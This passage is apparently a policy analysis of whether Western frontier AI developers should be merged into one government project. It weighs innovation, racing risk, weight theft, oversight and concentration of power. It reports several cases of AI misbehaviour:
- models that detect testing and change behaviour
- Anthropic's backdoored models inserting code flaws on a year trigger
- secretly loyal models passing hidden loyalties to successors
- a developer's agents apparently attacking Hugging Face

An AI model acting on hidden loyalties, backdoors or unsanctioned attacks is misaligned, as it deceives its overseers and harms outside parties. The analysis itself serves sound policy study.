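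On this account, merging companies slows progress most when they are neck and neck, as the American frontier developers seem to be. If one had pulled far ahead, the others might be contributing little, and a merger would slow progress less. But the study isn't conclusive. It looked at changes in profit margins, not at industries that went from seven companies to one, and Aamir Hashmi's 2013 study of American companies found that more competition was associated with slightly less innovation.

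A second study by Aghion, with different co-authors, is closer to the choice a government would face. Published in 2015, it used records of medium and large Chinese manufacturers from 1998 to 2007. Subsidies and tax breaks were associated with faster productivity growth when officials spread them across many companies in an industry, and the association was weaker when a few companies received most of the money. Officials did not hand out the subsidies at random, so the industries may have differed in other ways. The finding also may not carry over to frontier AI, because a manufacturer can often use a small subsidy well, but a developer with a tenth of the chips needed for a frontier model may be unable to build one.

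### Can one project pursue several approaches?

Suppose there are five plausible ways to solve an important research problem, each with a 30% chance of working within a year. If five companies each try a different one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%. A single project with five independent teams, each trying a different approach, has the same chance. If five companies all try the same approach, the chance is only 30%. So the country needs several approaches, which may or may not require several companies.

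The Manhattan Project shows that one organisation can pursue several approaches at once. In May 1942 its scientific leaders could not tell which of five ways to make the explosive material for a bomb would work best, so they recommended pursuing all five. They later dropped some, but still built huge plants for different methods at the same time. The whole project cost about $2 billion.

Having a second approach under way also helped at Los Alamos. The laboratory had planned a gun-type plutonium bomb, which would fire one piece of the metal into another. In 1944 its scientists found that plutonium from the project's reactors would start the chain reaction too early. They abandoned the design that July and turned to implosion, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides. A small group had been studying implosion since 1943, when many colleagues doubted it would work. The first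 implosion bomb exploded in a test in New Mexico in July 1945.

The Manhattan Project did, however, benefit from a uranium enrichment method that it had passed over and an independent programme had kept alive. The physicist Philip Abelson had developed the method for the Navy. In spring 1944, when the project's own enrichment plants were in difficulty, Oppenheimer told Groves about Abelson's work, and Groves had a plant built at Oak Ridge to use the method. The slightly enriched uranium it produced became the starting material for the other plants.

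The comparison with AI also has limits. The Manhattan Project scaled up work that had been small and poorly funded, so it was almost certain to speed that work up, whereas a single AI project would replace companies that already spend tens of billions of dollars. Groves had wartime powers, a clear goal and enough money to try methods that might fail. An AI project under pressure to show Congress results each year might close its less promising teams.

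American developers have taken turns in the lead. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for about ten months until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in March 2024. Over the following year, OpenAI, Google and xAI each held first place, with xAI reaching it in February 2025, when the company was less than two years old. If a government had shut down every developer except the leader in February 2024, it would have stopped three companies that soon did at least as well.

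These changes make it hard to argue that officials could safely pick the best developer from current rankings. They also suggest that one company's methods rarely stay out of reach of the others for long, which weakens the claim that secrecy wastes a great deal of research. They do not prove that competition made AI progress faster. The winning margins were often small, votes measure what users like as well as how capable a model is, and companies release models at different times, so some overtaking would happen even among equally good developers.

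### Does antitrust enforcement help China?

Many American writers oppose antitrust suits against large technology companies because they think China would benefit. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that advanced AI needs enormous amounts of data, compute and energy, which the largest companies are best able to pay for. These companies had committed $320 billion to AI for 2025. Jessica Melugin adds in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Current Antitrust Actions Endanger America’s AI Edge* that much of this money comes from the businesses the government wanted to break up. The FTC, for instance, was trying to make Meta sell Instagram, which brought in 27% of the company's revenue in 2021.

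This point about money is reasonable, but it would have mattered more if the government had got the rulings it wanted. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, though he did order it to share some search data with competitors. That November another judge ruled for Meta. Both suits dated from 2020, so the companies had planned their record spending while the cases were pending, and the prospect of a break-up had evidently not stopped them from investing.

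*To Lead the World in AI Development*, by the industry association CCIA, cites Mehta's ruling as recognition that competition works better than intervention in a fast-moving field. That argument is awkward for supporters of a single champion. A break-up was less necessary because new AI developers had begun to threaten Google's search business. If the government merged those developers into Google, that reason for not breaking up Google would disappear.

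R Street's example is Xerox, the American pioneer of photocopying. After an antitrust case in the 1970s, Xerox had to open its patents to competitors, and Japanese companies took much of its market. R Street accepts that American customers got cheaper copiers. It is hard to say how much of the loss the case caused, because Xerox concentrated on large, expensive machines and left room for competitors to sell smaller ones. Sharing the Bell patents worked out better for the United States, since many of the newcomers that used them were American. A judge or official who wanted AI developers to share technology could limit the sharing to companies the government trusted.

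According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *FTC’s Aggressive Antitrust Enforcement Threatens U.S. Advantage in AI Development*, the economist Joseph Sullivan found that countries with stricter competition policy tend to have lower growth and higher inflation. He estimates that adopting Canada's policies would lower American output by $134 billion, or about half a percent. Comparisons between whole countries are weak evidence about AI, because countries with different competition policies differ in many other ways.

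Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal reply to the China argument in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024). They say that companies without competition or regulation invent less and try to stop others from inventing. They also regard dependence on one supplier as a security risk in itself. Such a supplier can raise its prices or refuse to cooperate, as Elon Musk did when he declined to extend his Starlink satellite service for a Ukrainian attack. A fault in its software can disable every agency that relies on it. They answer the example of Bell Labs by saying that AT&T was a closely regulated monopoly.

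They also doubt that companies will put national security before profit, since several large American technology companies do business in China or have tried to. They propose that the government build its own data centres and models alongside private ones, and regulate the private companies rather like utilities. This would increase the number of developers. Their criticism is aimed at lightly regulated champions, so it applies less well to a single project under firm government control, although such a project would still leave the government with only one supplier.

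Neither side has much direct evidence about AI, and they interpreted the success of China's DeepSeek differently. Critics of big technology companies took it as a sign that American companies had grown too large to innovate. ITIF's *Why Is the FTC Working With Temu While China Advances in AI?* (2025) answered that large American companies had done the work behind today's AI, and that China's progress was a reason not to attack them. Both are partly right. Google invented the transformer, the key design in today's AI models, but OpenAI, a much younger company, used it to build ChatGPT, the product that competitors had to match.

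The case against antitrust enforcement is a poor argument for a single project, because one can oppose both breaking up large companies and merging them. R Street says that large companies should not be immune from antitrust law, but that suits should deal with particular violations. The companies it defends, such as Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, compete with one another in AI.

Even if a merger sped up American research, it might not widen the lead over China. Forethought suggests that China could respond by merging its own developers or by trying to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips.

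### Do rising costs make a single developer inevitable?

Some people support a single project because they expect to end up with one anyway. They argue that if each new model costs several times as much as the last, companies will drop out until only one can pay, so the government might as well organise the merger early and on good terms. Forethought agrees that rising costs will tend to reduce the number of developers, but not that the number must fall to one.

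Suppose a frontier model costs $50 billion to develop and customers will spend $120 billion on such models. Two developers can split the market, take $60 billion each and make a profit. A third would bring each company's share down to $40 billion, and all three would lose money. So the market can support two developers, even though one could serve all the customers more cheaply.

This calculation assumes that competition leaves total spending unchanged. If a price war cut spending from $120 billion to $90 billion, each of the two developers would take in $45 billion and lose money, and one might leave the market. Companies that sell nearly identical models are most exposed to this risk. They can avoid it by specialising or by drawing on profits from another business, as Google can with search.

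Other expensive industries have ended up with different numbers of companies. Boeing and Airbus share the market for large airliners. More than twenty companies made the most advanced chips at the start of the century, and only three do now. ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on those chips, after its Japanese competitors gave up on the technology. A single AI developer could therefore emerge without any government decision, because antitrust law restricts mergers but doesn't stop rivals from giving up.

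In AI, though, following the leader gets cheaper over time, even as the cost of leading rises. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability each year to about a third of what it was, and perhaps to much less. At that rate, a model that needs $9 billion of compute today would need $3 billion next year and $1 billion the year after, even if chips got no cheaper. A company that can't afford to build the largest model may still sell a good one and try for the lead later.

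Recursive self-improvement could also leave a single developer. If AI systems become good enough at AI research, the leader's models could help it build better models, which would help it even more, and the others might never catch up. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would keep accelerating by itself if a one-point rise in a standard index of AI capability made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the gain at 9% for the period since coding agents appeared, based on what engineers report about their own work. That is below the threshold, but they think the effect has been growing and don't rule out crossing it soon.

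Above the threshold, even a small lead could become permanent, and the time lost in a merger could be very damaging. Forethought takes this danger seriously but thinks governments could prevent it. They could supervise how the leader trains and uses its models, or require it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. They could also make it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best, a measure that counts better methods as well as more chips. Rivals could then always start not too far behind. The government would have to be willing to enforce these rules against the company it may depend on most.

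AI will probably become too important to national security for the government to leave alone. This is the remaining argument that a single project is inevitable, but governments can be closely involved with several companies at once. The Pentagon buys combat aircraft from more than one manufacturer, and Forethought points to defence contracts and public-private partnerships as alternatives to a single project.

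## Would one project be more cautious and harder to steal from?

Supporters of a single project expect it to be safer as well as faster. Developers in a race may skip tests or put off safety research to finish first, and each holds secrets that a spy could steal. A single project would have no domestic competitor to beat and only one set of secrets to guard. But it might alarm China, attract more determined spies and make mistakes that nobody outside could notice.

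### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the worry about racing into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first true AI, which is so powerful that only the winner matters. The model uses these quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, or its skill at building AI. It is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ.
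- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is its capability minus its safety, c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. When µ is high, capability matters more than cutting corners on safety.

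Suppose two teams know that their capabilities are 1.6 and 1.3, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, it would score 1.1, and the follower would cut its own safety to just under 0.2 to win, because letting the leader win is worth nothing to it. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its safety to 0.3, which gives it a score of 1.3, the most the follower can reach. So the leader wins with a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity were 0.5, the follower would have less to gain from winning, so the leader could keep a safety level of 0.6, and the risk would fall to 40%.

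The calculation changes if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each of the n teams then has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety level, s, by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the risk of disaster also rises by 0.01. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). With seven teams, a µ of 2 and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 2/7, so the risk of disaster is 71%.

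The paper's formulas give the following risks of disaster when µ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 71% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 7 | 0.5 | 43% | 56% | 55% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Fewer teams and less hostility both make the race safer in this model, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge. But more teams can be slightly safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

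Surprisingly, the race in the model is safest when teams know nothing about capabilities, even their own. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. If this also happens in practice, public rankings of AI models add to the danger.

### How far to trust the model

The formulas apply only to races with at least two teams, but the model's logic implies that a team without rivals would choose complete safety, because it would gain nothing by choosing less. That overstates how safe a single project would be. It assumes that complete safety is possible, that the team knows how to achieve it, and that beating a rival is the only reason to hurry. A real project would also want revenue or military results quickly.

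A merger also wouldn't make the project pay for harm it did to others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when the harm falls on third parties or is hard to trace. A merger would help only with competition, which the report lists as a separate problem because a company that spends heavily on reducing risk may fall behind one that puts speed first.

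In another respect, the model may understate the risk of having many developers, because in the model a careless team that loses the race does no harm. If seven developers each had an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one did so would be 52%.

Some experimental evidence suggests that competition makes people less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster. Players who were behind were more likely to choose it, and players also considered their opponent's earlier choices. The experiment is weaker evidence about companies, whose managers have far more to lose than players in a game. Anthropic's postponed training run shows that a developer with strong competitors will sometimes slow down alone.

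*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer gains from arriving early but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. If they race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule limiting the share of computing each used for research would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. If only one developer adopted the slower pace, its rivals would slow down only partway, and the risk would fall much less.

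Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario, so the model doesn't show that AI is this dangerous, but it is useful for comparing remedies. Gan sets the common rule at the pace that is best for the three developers jointly, which is presumably also the pace that a company owning all three would choose. In the model, then, a binding rule would make the developers as cautious as a merger would, while keeping them separate. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race.

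### Would a larger lead buy time?

Even if a single project ended the race at home, the race with China would continue. Aschenbrenner thought a single project would help there too, because a country that is well ahead can slow down without being overtaken. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote his claim that the United States could "cash in" part of a "healthy lead" to get safety right. With a six-month lead, for example, it could spend four months on extra safety work and still finish first.

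A theoretical paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), describes a similar pattern. It models two firms that can race, pause or choose any speed in between, and the danger grows as the most capable AI gets further ahead of what safety research can handle. In this pattern, the leader races to a chosen distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. The firm behind never pauses, so a lead allows the leader to be cautious only until its rival draws level.

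This works only if the merger enlarges the lead, and it may not. In the earlier calculation for a year's research, the merger's effect on the leader ranged from losing one month to gaining two and a half. A six-month lead would then be between five and eight and a half months.

Even the larger figure, two and a half months, might not add much safety. In Gan's model, when the three developers are racing, each extra month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, the total danger over the takeoff period, by about 0.083. Two and a half months would lower it from 1.39 to about 1.18, and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 69%. The common rule does much better because it adds more than four years of delay, and nobody expects a merger to put the United States four years further ahead.

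China might also merge its own developers. If it gained the same two and a half months, the American lead would be back to six months. Even if China got no faster, greater hostility could cancel the gain in safety. In the two-team example, a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5 allowed the leader a safety level of 0.6. If the merger doubled the lead to 0.6 but also raised enmity to 1, because each government now regarded the other's success as a catastrophe, the leader's safety level would still be 0.6. If Chinese developers reacted to falling further behind as the players in the experiment did, they would also take more risks than before.

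Forethought thinks a merger would probably intensify the race between the two countries, but admits it could be wrong, for instance if China lacked the chips to keep up.

### Would it choose to pause?

A single project could set rules for stopping more easily because, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, it could adopt one set of danger thresholds without worrying that a less careful American company would overtake it. The paper recommends that any technical employee be able to halt a training run immediately, with more senior approval required for longer halts. Before training resumed, the technical team would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the risk was acceptable. According to the paper, such evidence may not be available in time for very advanced models, so the project would probably have to pause at some point.

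But the same report warns that if tests were inconclusive, the project might accept some risk of catastrophe for fear that an adversary would get ahead. Forethought adds that a government that had merged its developers to beat China would find it politically awkward to tell them to stop, even with a bigger lead than it would otherwise have had.

The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. The United States started it largely because it feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944, American investigators who had followed the Allied armies into Europe had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos for reasons of conscience, but the rest carried on and tested a bomb in July 1945. This suggests that the disappearance of the original rival may not be enough to stop such a project, although the war against Japan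 had by then given this one another purpose.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the people in charge would want to use the lead to work on safety. They point out that the Trump administration has promised global dominance in AI but shown little concern about whether superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would do what its makers intended.

### Would it provoke China?

Those who want to race for superintelligence usually assume that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept both assumptions and argue that they make a race self-defeating. If the technology could disable China's nuclear deterrent, the Chinese government would see an American project as a threat to its survival. China could steal the results and keep pace. If American security prevented theft, China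 might sabotage or bomb the data centres before the project finished.

Katzke and Futerman find a problem with each of the three ways the United States might avoid this. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no need to race. The United States might keep the project secret, but huge data centres and their power supply are hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no spare time for safety.

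They conclude that both countries would prefer restraint if each could trust the other. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it should get 2 and the other 0, but the paper's table swaps these two numbers, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the other country did. With the corrected payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other will too.

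The result depends on how much winning alone is worth. Katzke and Futerman give it a low value because they expect it to bring war, loss of control or the end of democracy at home. Someone who thought the United States could win safely might value it at more than 10, and then each country would do best to race, whatever the other did. Better evidence about whether anyone can control superintelligence would do more to settle this than further game theory.

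Rendall and colleagues take the danger of war seriously but give reasons to doubt it. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and their leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it has nearly arrived. They also argue that China doesn't yet appear to be racing towards it, although it might start if it believed America was. To show where such a race could lead, they quote a warning from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, that fear of losing could make officials "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" of AI.

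Most of this applies to any American race for superintelligence, including one among seven private companies. A merger would probably make China more nervous, because a government that combines its best developers in one defence project looks as if it is building a weapon. But a single project would be easier to include in an international agreement, because Chinese inspectors would have one American organisation to check instead of seven, and the President could order it to comply.

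### Would the model weights be safer?

Suppose each of the seven developers has a 5% chance a year of losing its model weights to a foreign intelligence service. If the break-ins are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is about 30%. A single project would be safer unless its own annual risk reached about 30%, six times that of each company.

The threat of theft might be much greater for a single project, because a thief would gain more. A spy inside it could get the best model in the country and the research of all the companies that had joined, while a spy who robs one of seven companies gets only that company's model, which may not be the best. Forethought therefore expects more serious attacks, which might also start earlier, before the project's defences were ready.

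The project would still have fewer security systems to maintain, more money to spend on each and closer help from the intelligence agencies. But some risks grow with size. If the government expanded the project to 10,000 employees, foreign agents would have more people to bribe or blackmail than at seven companies with 1,000 each. Forethought concludes that a merger would probably make the weights harder to steal, but would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill and a stronger motive.

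Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its wartime secrecy and guarded sites. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy of it. Katzke and Futerman add that very strict security has drawbacks, since constant surveillance could put off good researchers and gathering everything in a few guarded places would make the project easier to destroy in one attack.

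The government could also protect several developers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a finding by RAND, an American research organisation, that developers may be unable to stop theft by well-resourced states without government help. That is a good argument for helping developers, but helping them doesn't require a merger. The Defense Department already sets security rules for thousands of private companies that do classified work. It could require similar protection at all frontier developers, vet their staff and warn them about attacks.

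The security rules would have to be compulsory, because strict security slows research and a company that was alone in adopting it might fall behind. Seven secure developers would also need more guards, vetting and specialist staff than one. If good counter-intelligence officers were scarce, the government might protect seven projects only moderately when it could have protected a single project well.

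State protection isn't perfect either. In 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty to helping hackers steal data on American military aircraft, including Boeing's C-17. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers had taken background-check records on more than 21 million people from its personnel office.

A competitor can copy a public model without breaking in, by asking it millions of questions and training its own model on the answers. A single project could prevent this by restricting who used its models, but the government could impose the same restrictions on several companies.

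### Who would notice a mistake?

Competitors have a selfish reason to look for faults in one another's products, as the case of Claude Fable 5 suggests. Forethought calls this kind of pressure a "race to the top". Developers may also publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, or build safer models if customers want them and can tell the difference. One careful company can show that a precaution is affordable, which makes it harder for its rivals to refuse the same precaution and easier for officials to require it.

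Suppose a project's own testers have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If two rival companies also examined the model, and each independently had the same chance of missing it, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time. The real benefit would be smaller, because developers use similar training methods and tests and so tend to overlook the same things. Rivals also can't examine a model that a competitor keeps to itself, and the most dangerous models may be the ones that developers use only internally.

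Testing frontier models is hard enough that additional testers are valuable. Rendall and colleagues note that these models can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour as a result.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that a developer can miss what its own systems are doing. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Outside victims of a single project could still complain, but fewer outsiders would know enough to work out what had gone wrong, and secrecy rules might stop insiders from telling them.

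Employees would also lose the option of moving to a rival. A researcher whose company ignores their warnings can now take a job at another frontier developer. If there were only one project, they would have to win the argument or leave the field. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, an organisation's incentives are likely to favour people who take a relaxed view of the risks. The paper recommends a formal process for hearing dissent that lets employees stay anonymous, and separate safety teams that pursue different approaches.

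In 1952 the American government partly made up for the lack of competition in its nuclear weapons programme by opening a second design laboratory, at Livermore in California, to compete with Los Alamos. Scientists at each laboratory have since reviewed the other's weapons. A single AI project could also set up two laboratories, but both would answer to the same officials, who could tell both to hurry.

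## What would one project do to the balance of power?

The most serious objection to a single project is that the people in charge of it might use it to seize power, or to keep power after losing the right to it. This could happen even if the project were fast, careful and well guarded.

### How a small group could take over

Rulers need many people's cooperation, and those people sometimes refuse. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor of Germany. Civil servants ignored his orders, workers went on strike, and he gave up four days later. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the members out and that he hadn't done so. The members voted 190 to 0 against martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six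 hours after declaring it.

AI could remove this check if it did the work of soldiers, police and officials. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, or one for every 180 citizens. A government with enough chips could use AI models to read everyone's messages with only a small staff. Replacing an army is much further off, because weapons still need crews and mechanics. Surveillance and propaganda would probably come first.

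The argument also assumes that the project alone would have the best AI, which is not true of any developer today. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) puts open-source and Chinese models only a few months behind the leading American ones. But a few months could become a decisive lead if AI sped up its own development. The number of copies a developer can run also matters, and it depends on chips. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has 71% of American compute, so it could run almost two and a half times as many copies of a model as everyone else in the country combined, even if they all had the same model.

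Finally, outsiders would have to be unable to see or resist what the project was doing. An experiment Anthropic published in 2025 shows how much access matters. Its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only question the model, as a customer would, and failed.

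If all these assumptions held, the few people who gave the AI its instructions could take control of the country, and nobody else would have the means to stop them. They might be able to do it gradually rather than in a sudden coup. An elected leader could use the project to find damaging information about judges and opponents, and weaken the limits on his power one at a time.

Some people would object to the project even if nobody abused it. The philosopher Philip Pettit describes freedom as not being at another person's mercy, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. On this view, citizens who depended on the goodwill of the project's controllers would have lost some of their freedom, however well the controllers behaved.

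### Obedient AI, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), identify three things that would make it easier for a small group to seize power: AI that is loyal to particular leaders, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable systems. The number of developers affects each differently.

Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, but if a head of state replaced them with AI systems that always obeyed their commander, nobody would be left to refuse. Having several developers would do little to prevent this, since a government could buy obedient systems from any of them.

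A hidden loyalty is harder to spot. A chief executive, or an employee with enough access, could train a model to secretly serve him while appearing to serve everybody. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. If secretly loyal models later did most of the work of building their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.

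With one project, the same corrupted model might end up in every ministry and army unit, and few experts outside the project would be able to find the fault. With four developers, a plotter would have four targets, but corrupting one developer's model would affect only part of the government.

Exclusive access depends most directly on the number of developers. A few people might have AI that was far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons, and use it before others caught up. Forethought points out that a developer with rivals has a strong reason to sell its best systems, because customers can otherwise go elsewhere. A single project could keep its best systems for itself. Competition does not guarantee public access, though. In June 2026, one developer limited access to its new models at the government's request.

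Nobody has yet carried out a coup with AI, so *AI-Enabled Coups* analyses what could happen. Forethought also published it, so it is not independent support for the organisation's views on a single project.

### Higher prices and a dependent government

A single project could do a lot of harm without anybody plotting a coup. Suppose it costs a developer $10 to have its AI do a certain job, and customers would order 90 million of these jobs a year at that price and a million fewer for each dollar added. A single project that maximized its profit would charge $55 and do 45 million jobs a year. If four developers each chose how many jobs to offer, a standard economic model predicts that the price would be $28 and they would do 72 million jobs in total.

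A government could order the project to charge less, or run it without profit. Officials would then decide what people paid, and perhaps who could use the best models. Forethought worries more about access than price, because it expects future AI to give people far more ability to shape their own lives. People without access would also find it harder to check what the government told them.

The project's owners could use their profits to influence politics, as AI leaders already do. Elon Musk put almost half a billion dollars into Republican campaigns in 2026, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally which AI risks*. Sam Altman would not commit to curbing AI companies' election spending, according to an Associated Press report relayed by the socialist site Workers' Voice (2026). Rival developers sometimes want different laws, so their lobbying partly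 cancels out, but a single project would have no rival developer to lobby against it.

The government would also depend on its only supplier. In the dispute over Claude, the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic because it had agreements with several competitors. If Anthropic had been the only frontier developer, excluding it would have meant going without frontier AI. The Pentagon would probably have had to accept the company's restrictions or try to take it over. People who approved of those restrictions might have welcomed the company's leverage, but a sole supplier could also use that leverage to demand higher prices or weaker regulation.

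One remedy is for the government to hold the model's weights itself. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, a preprint that makes broad claims on thin evidence, that a government with its own copy no longer depends on a vendor's policies. That is true of the copy it has, but a model falls behind within months, so the government would soon need the developer again.

### A developer that serves whoever holds office

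A favoured developer would also depend on officials for its position, because they could give its contracts and priority orders to another company or ask Congress to repeal its exemption. The R Street Institute warns that under central control, companies would concentrate on pleasing politicians to keep their protection and procurement contracts. A developer in this position might find it very hard to refuse a president's request for help against his opponents.

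Presidents can have this kind of influence over private companies too. According to *Oligarchical AI Neocolonialism*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November 2026 after President Trump personally intervened. If that is right, the head of the leading AI chip company owes his job to the President.

The next president would inherit the same influence. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, made a similar point in June, when he warned conservatives that a future Democratic administration would use the regulations they were considering against them (The Next Web, 2026).

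If the government and the developer needed each other, they could settle into a bargain in which the developer keeps its monopoly and the people in office get its help. Competitors often expose bargains like this because they lose out from them. Forethought also expects a single project to be closer to the government than several would be, partly because the President has limited time. If there were seven developers, he would probably be less involved with each.

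### Forethought's verdict

Forethought concludes that it is very unclear whether merging Western AGI development into one project would be good or bad. Its best guess is that a merger would probably be bad on balance, because of the concentration of power. It has not seen a plan for limiting a single project that looks nearly strong enough, and it asks what would stop the project from ignoring its limits once it had become very powerful. Forethought describes the analysis as a rough research note and names several ways it could be wrong:

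- The government may be able to protect one project from theft but not several.
- Regulation may fail to stop dangerous racing between companies.
- China may not speed up as much as the United States, so a merger would increase the American lead.
- Someone may design a reliable way for a single project to share its AI and prevent a coup.
- The danger from uncontrolled AI, or from the spread of terrible weapons, may outweigh the danger from concentrated power.
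- A good single project may be politically achievable, or the achievable versions of several projects may be bad.
- A merger may be inevitable after all.

Whether a single project is worth the risk depends heavily on how likely someone thinks each danger is. Suppose it cut the risk of AI taking over by a fifth but added 3 percentage points to the risk of permanent dictatorship, and suppose the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who put the takeover risk at 10% would expect it to fall by 2 points, which is less than the 3 points added, and should oppose the merger. Someone who put it at 50% would expect a fall of 10 points and should favour the merger. Forethought's paper puts the takeover risk below 10%.

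A person who used AI to seize power might also lose control of the AI, because they would have to trust it with weapons and secrets.

Forethought thinks the number of projects matters less than how well they are governed. A single project could be an unchecked monopoly run by friends of the President, or an accountable organisation that let many companies adapt and sell its models. Several projects could have sensible rules or useless ones.

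### Why an elected government might be the better controller

Keeping several companies also leaves a few people with enormous power, because the companies' unelected chief executives would control the most capable AI. Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that AI is a weapon of mass destruction and should not be left to oligarchs.

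Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a future in which the first developer to build AGI quickly gains so much power that it becomes, in effect, a world government. It argues that if the AI obeyed the chief executive, he would probably become an autocrat. If the AI obeyed the company's formal rules, he might still outwit or ignore the board. If the board kept control, power would rest with the largest shareholders, who probably represent a small part of society.

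Company rules were never meant to restrain political power, and nobody has tested whether they can. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 but could not keep him out for a week. Democratic government has a much better record of restraining power. Voters can remove a president, legislators can refuse him money, and judges can rule against him.

A government would probably also intervene if a private company came close to this kind of power. It might then take over in a hurry, without involving its allies or working out who should control the AI. That is a good reason to plan for public control before an emergency.

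Some developers are sympathetic to the idea. In March 2026 Altman said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

Yet Forethought also thinks a private company is the least likely developer to become a world government, because its own government can monitor it and take it over by force. No one else in the country has the same power over a government project. Forethought would therefore prefer a project run by a coalition of democracies, so that the other members could resist if one became authoritarian. It adds that these reasons apply only if this future is a serious possibility, and that other considerations could outweigh them.

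The spread of dangerous capabilities is another strong reason to have fewer developers. Suppose a model without safeguards could help one person make a deadly virus, and 50 employees at each developer can use such a model. Four developers would then have 200 people who could misuse or leak it, while a single project might have 50. Each extra developer adds to this danger but also makes a coup harder, because a coup works best when nobody else has comparable AI. Someone who fears a man-made pandemic more than a coup has good reason to prefer a single project.

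### The 2026 calls for public ownership

In June 2026 public ownership of AI became a prominent political proposal in the United States. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Bernie Sanders, a socialist senator from Vermont, outlined a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The shares would go into a public fund that would make payments to Americans. The government would vote its shares and have equal representation on each company's board, so it could block decisions that hurt the public.

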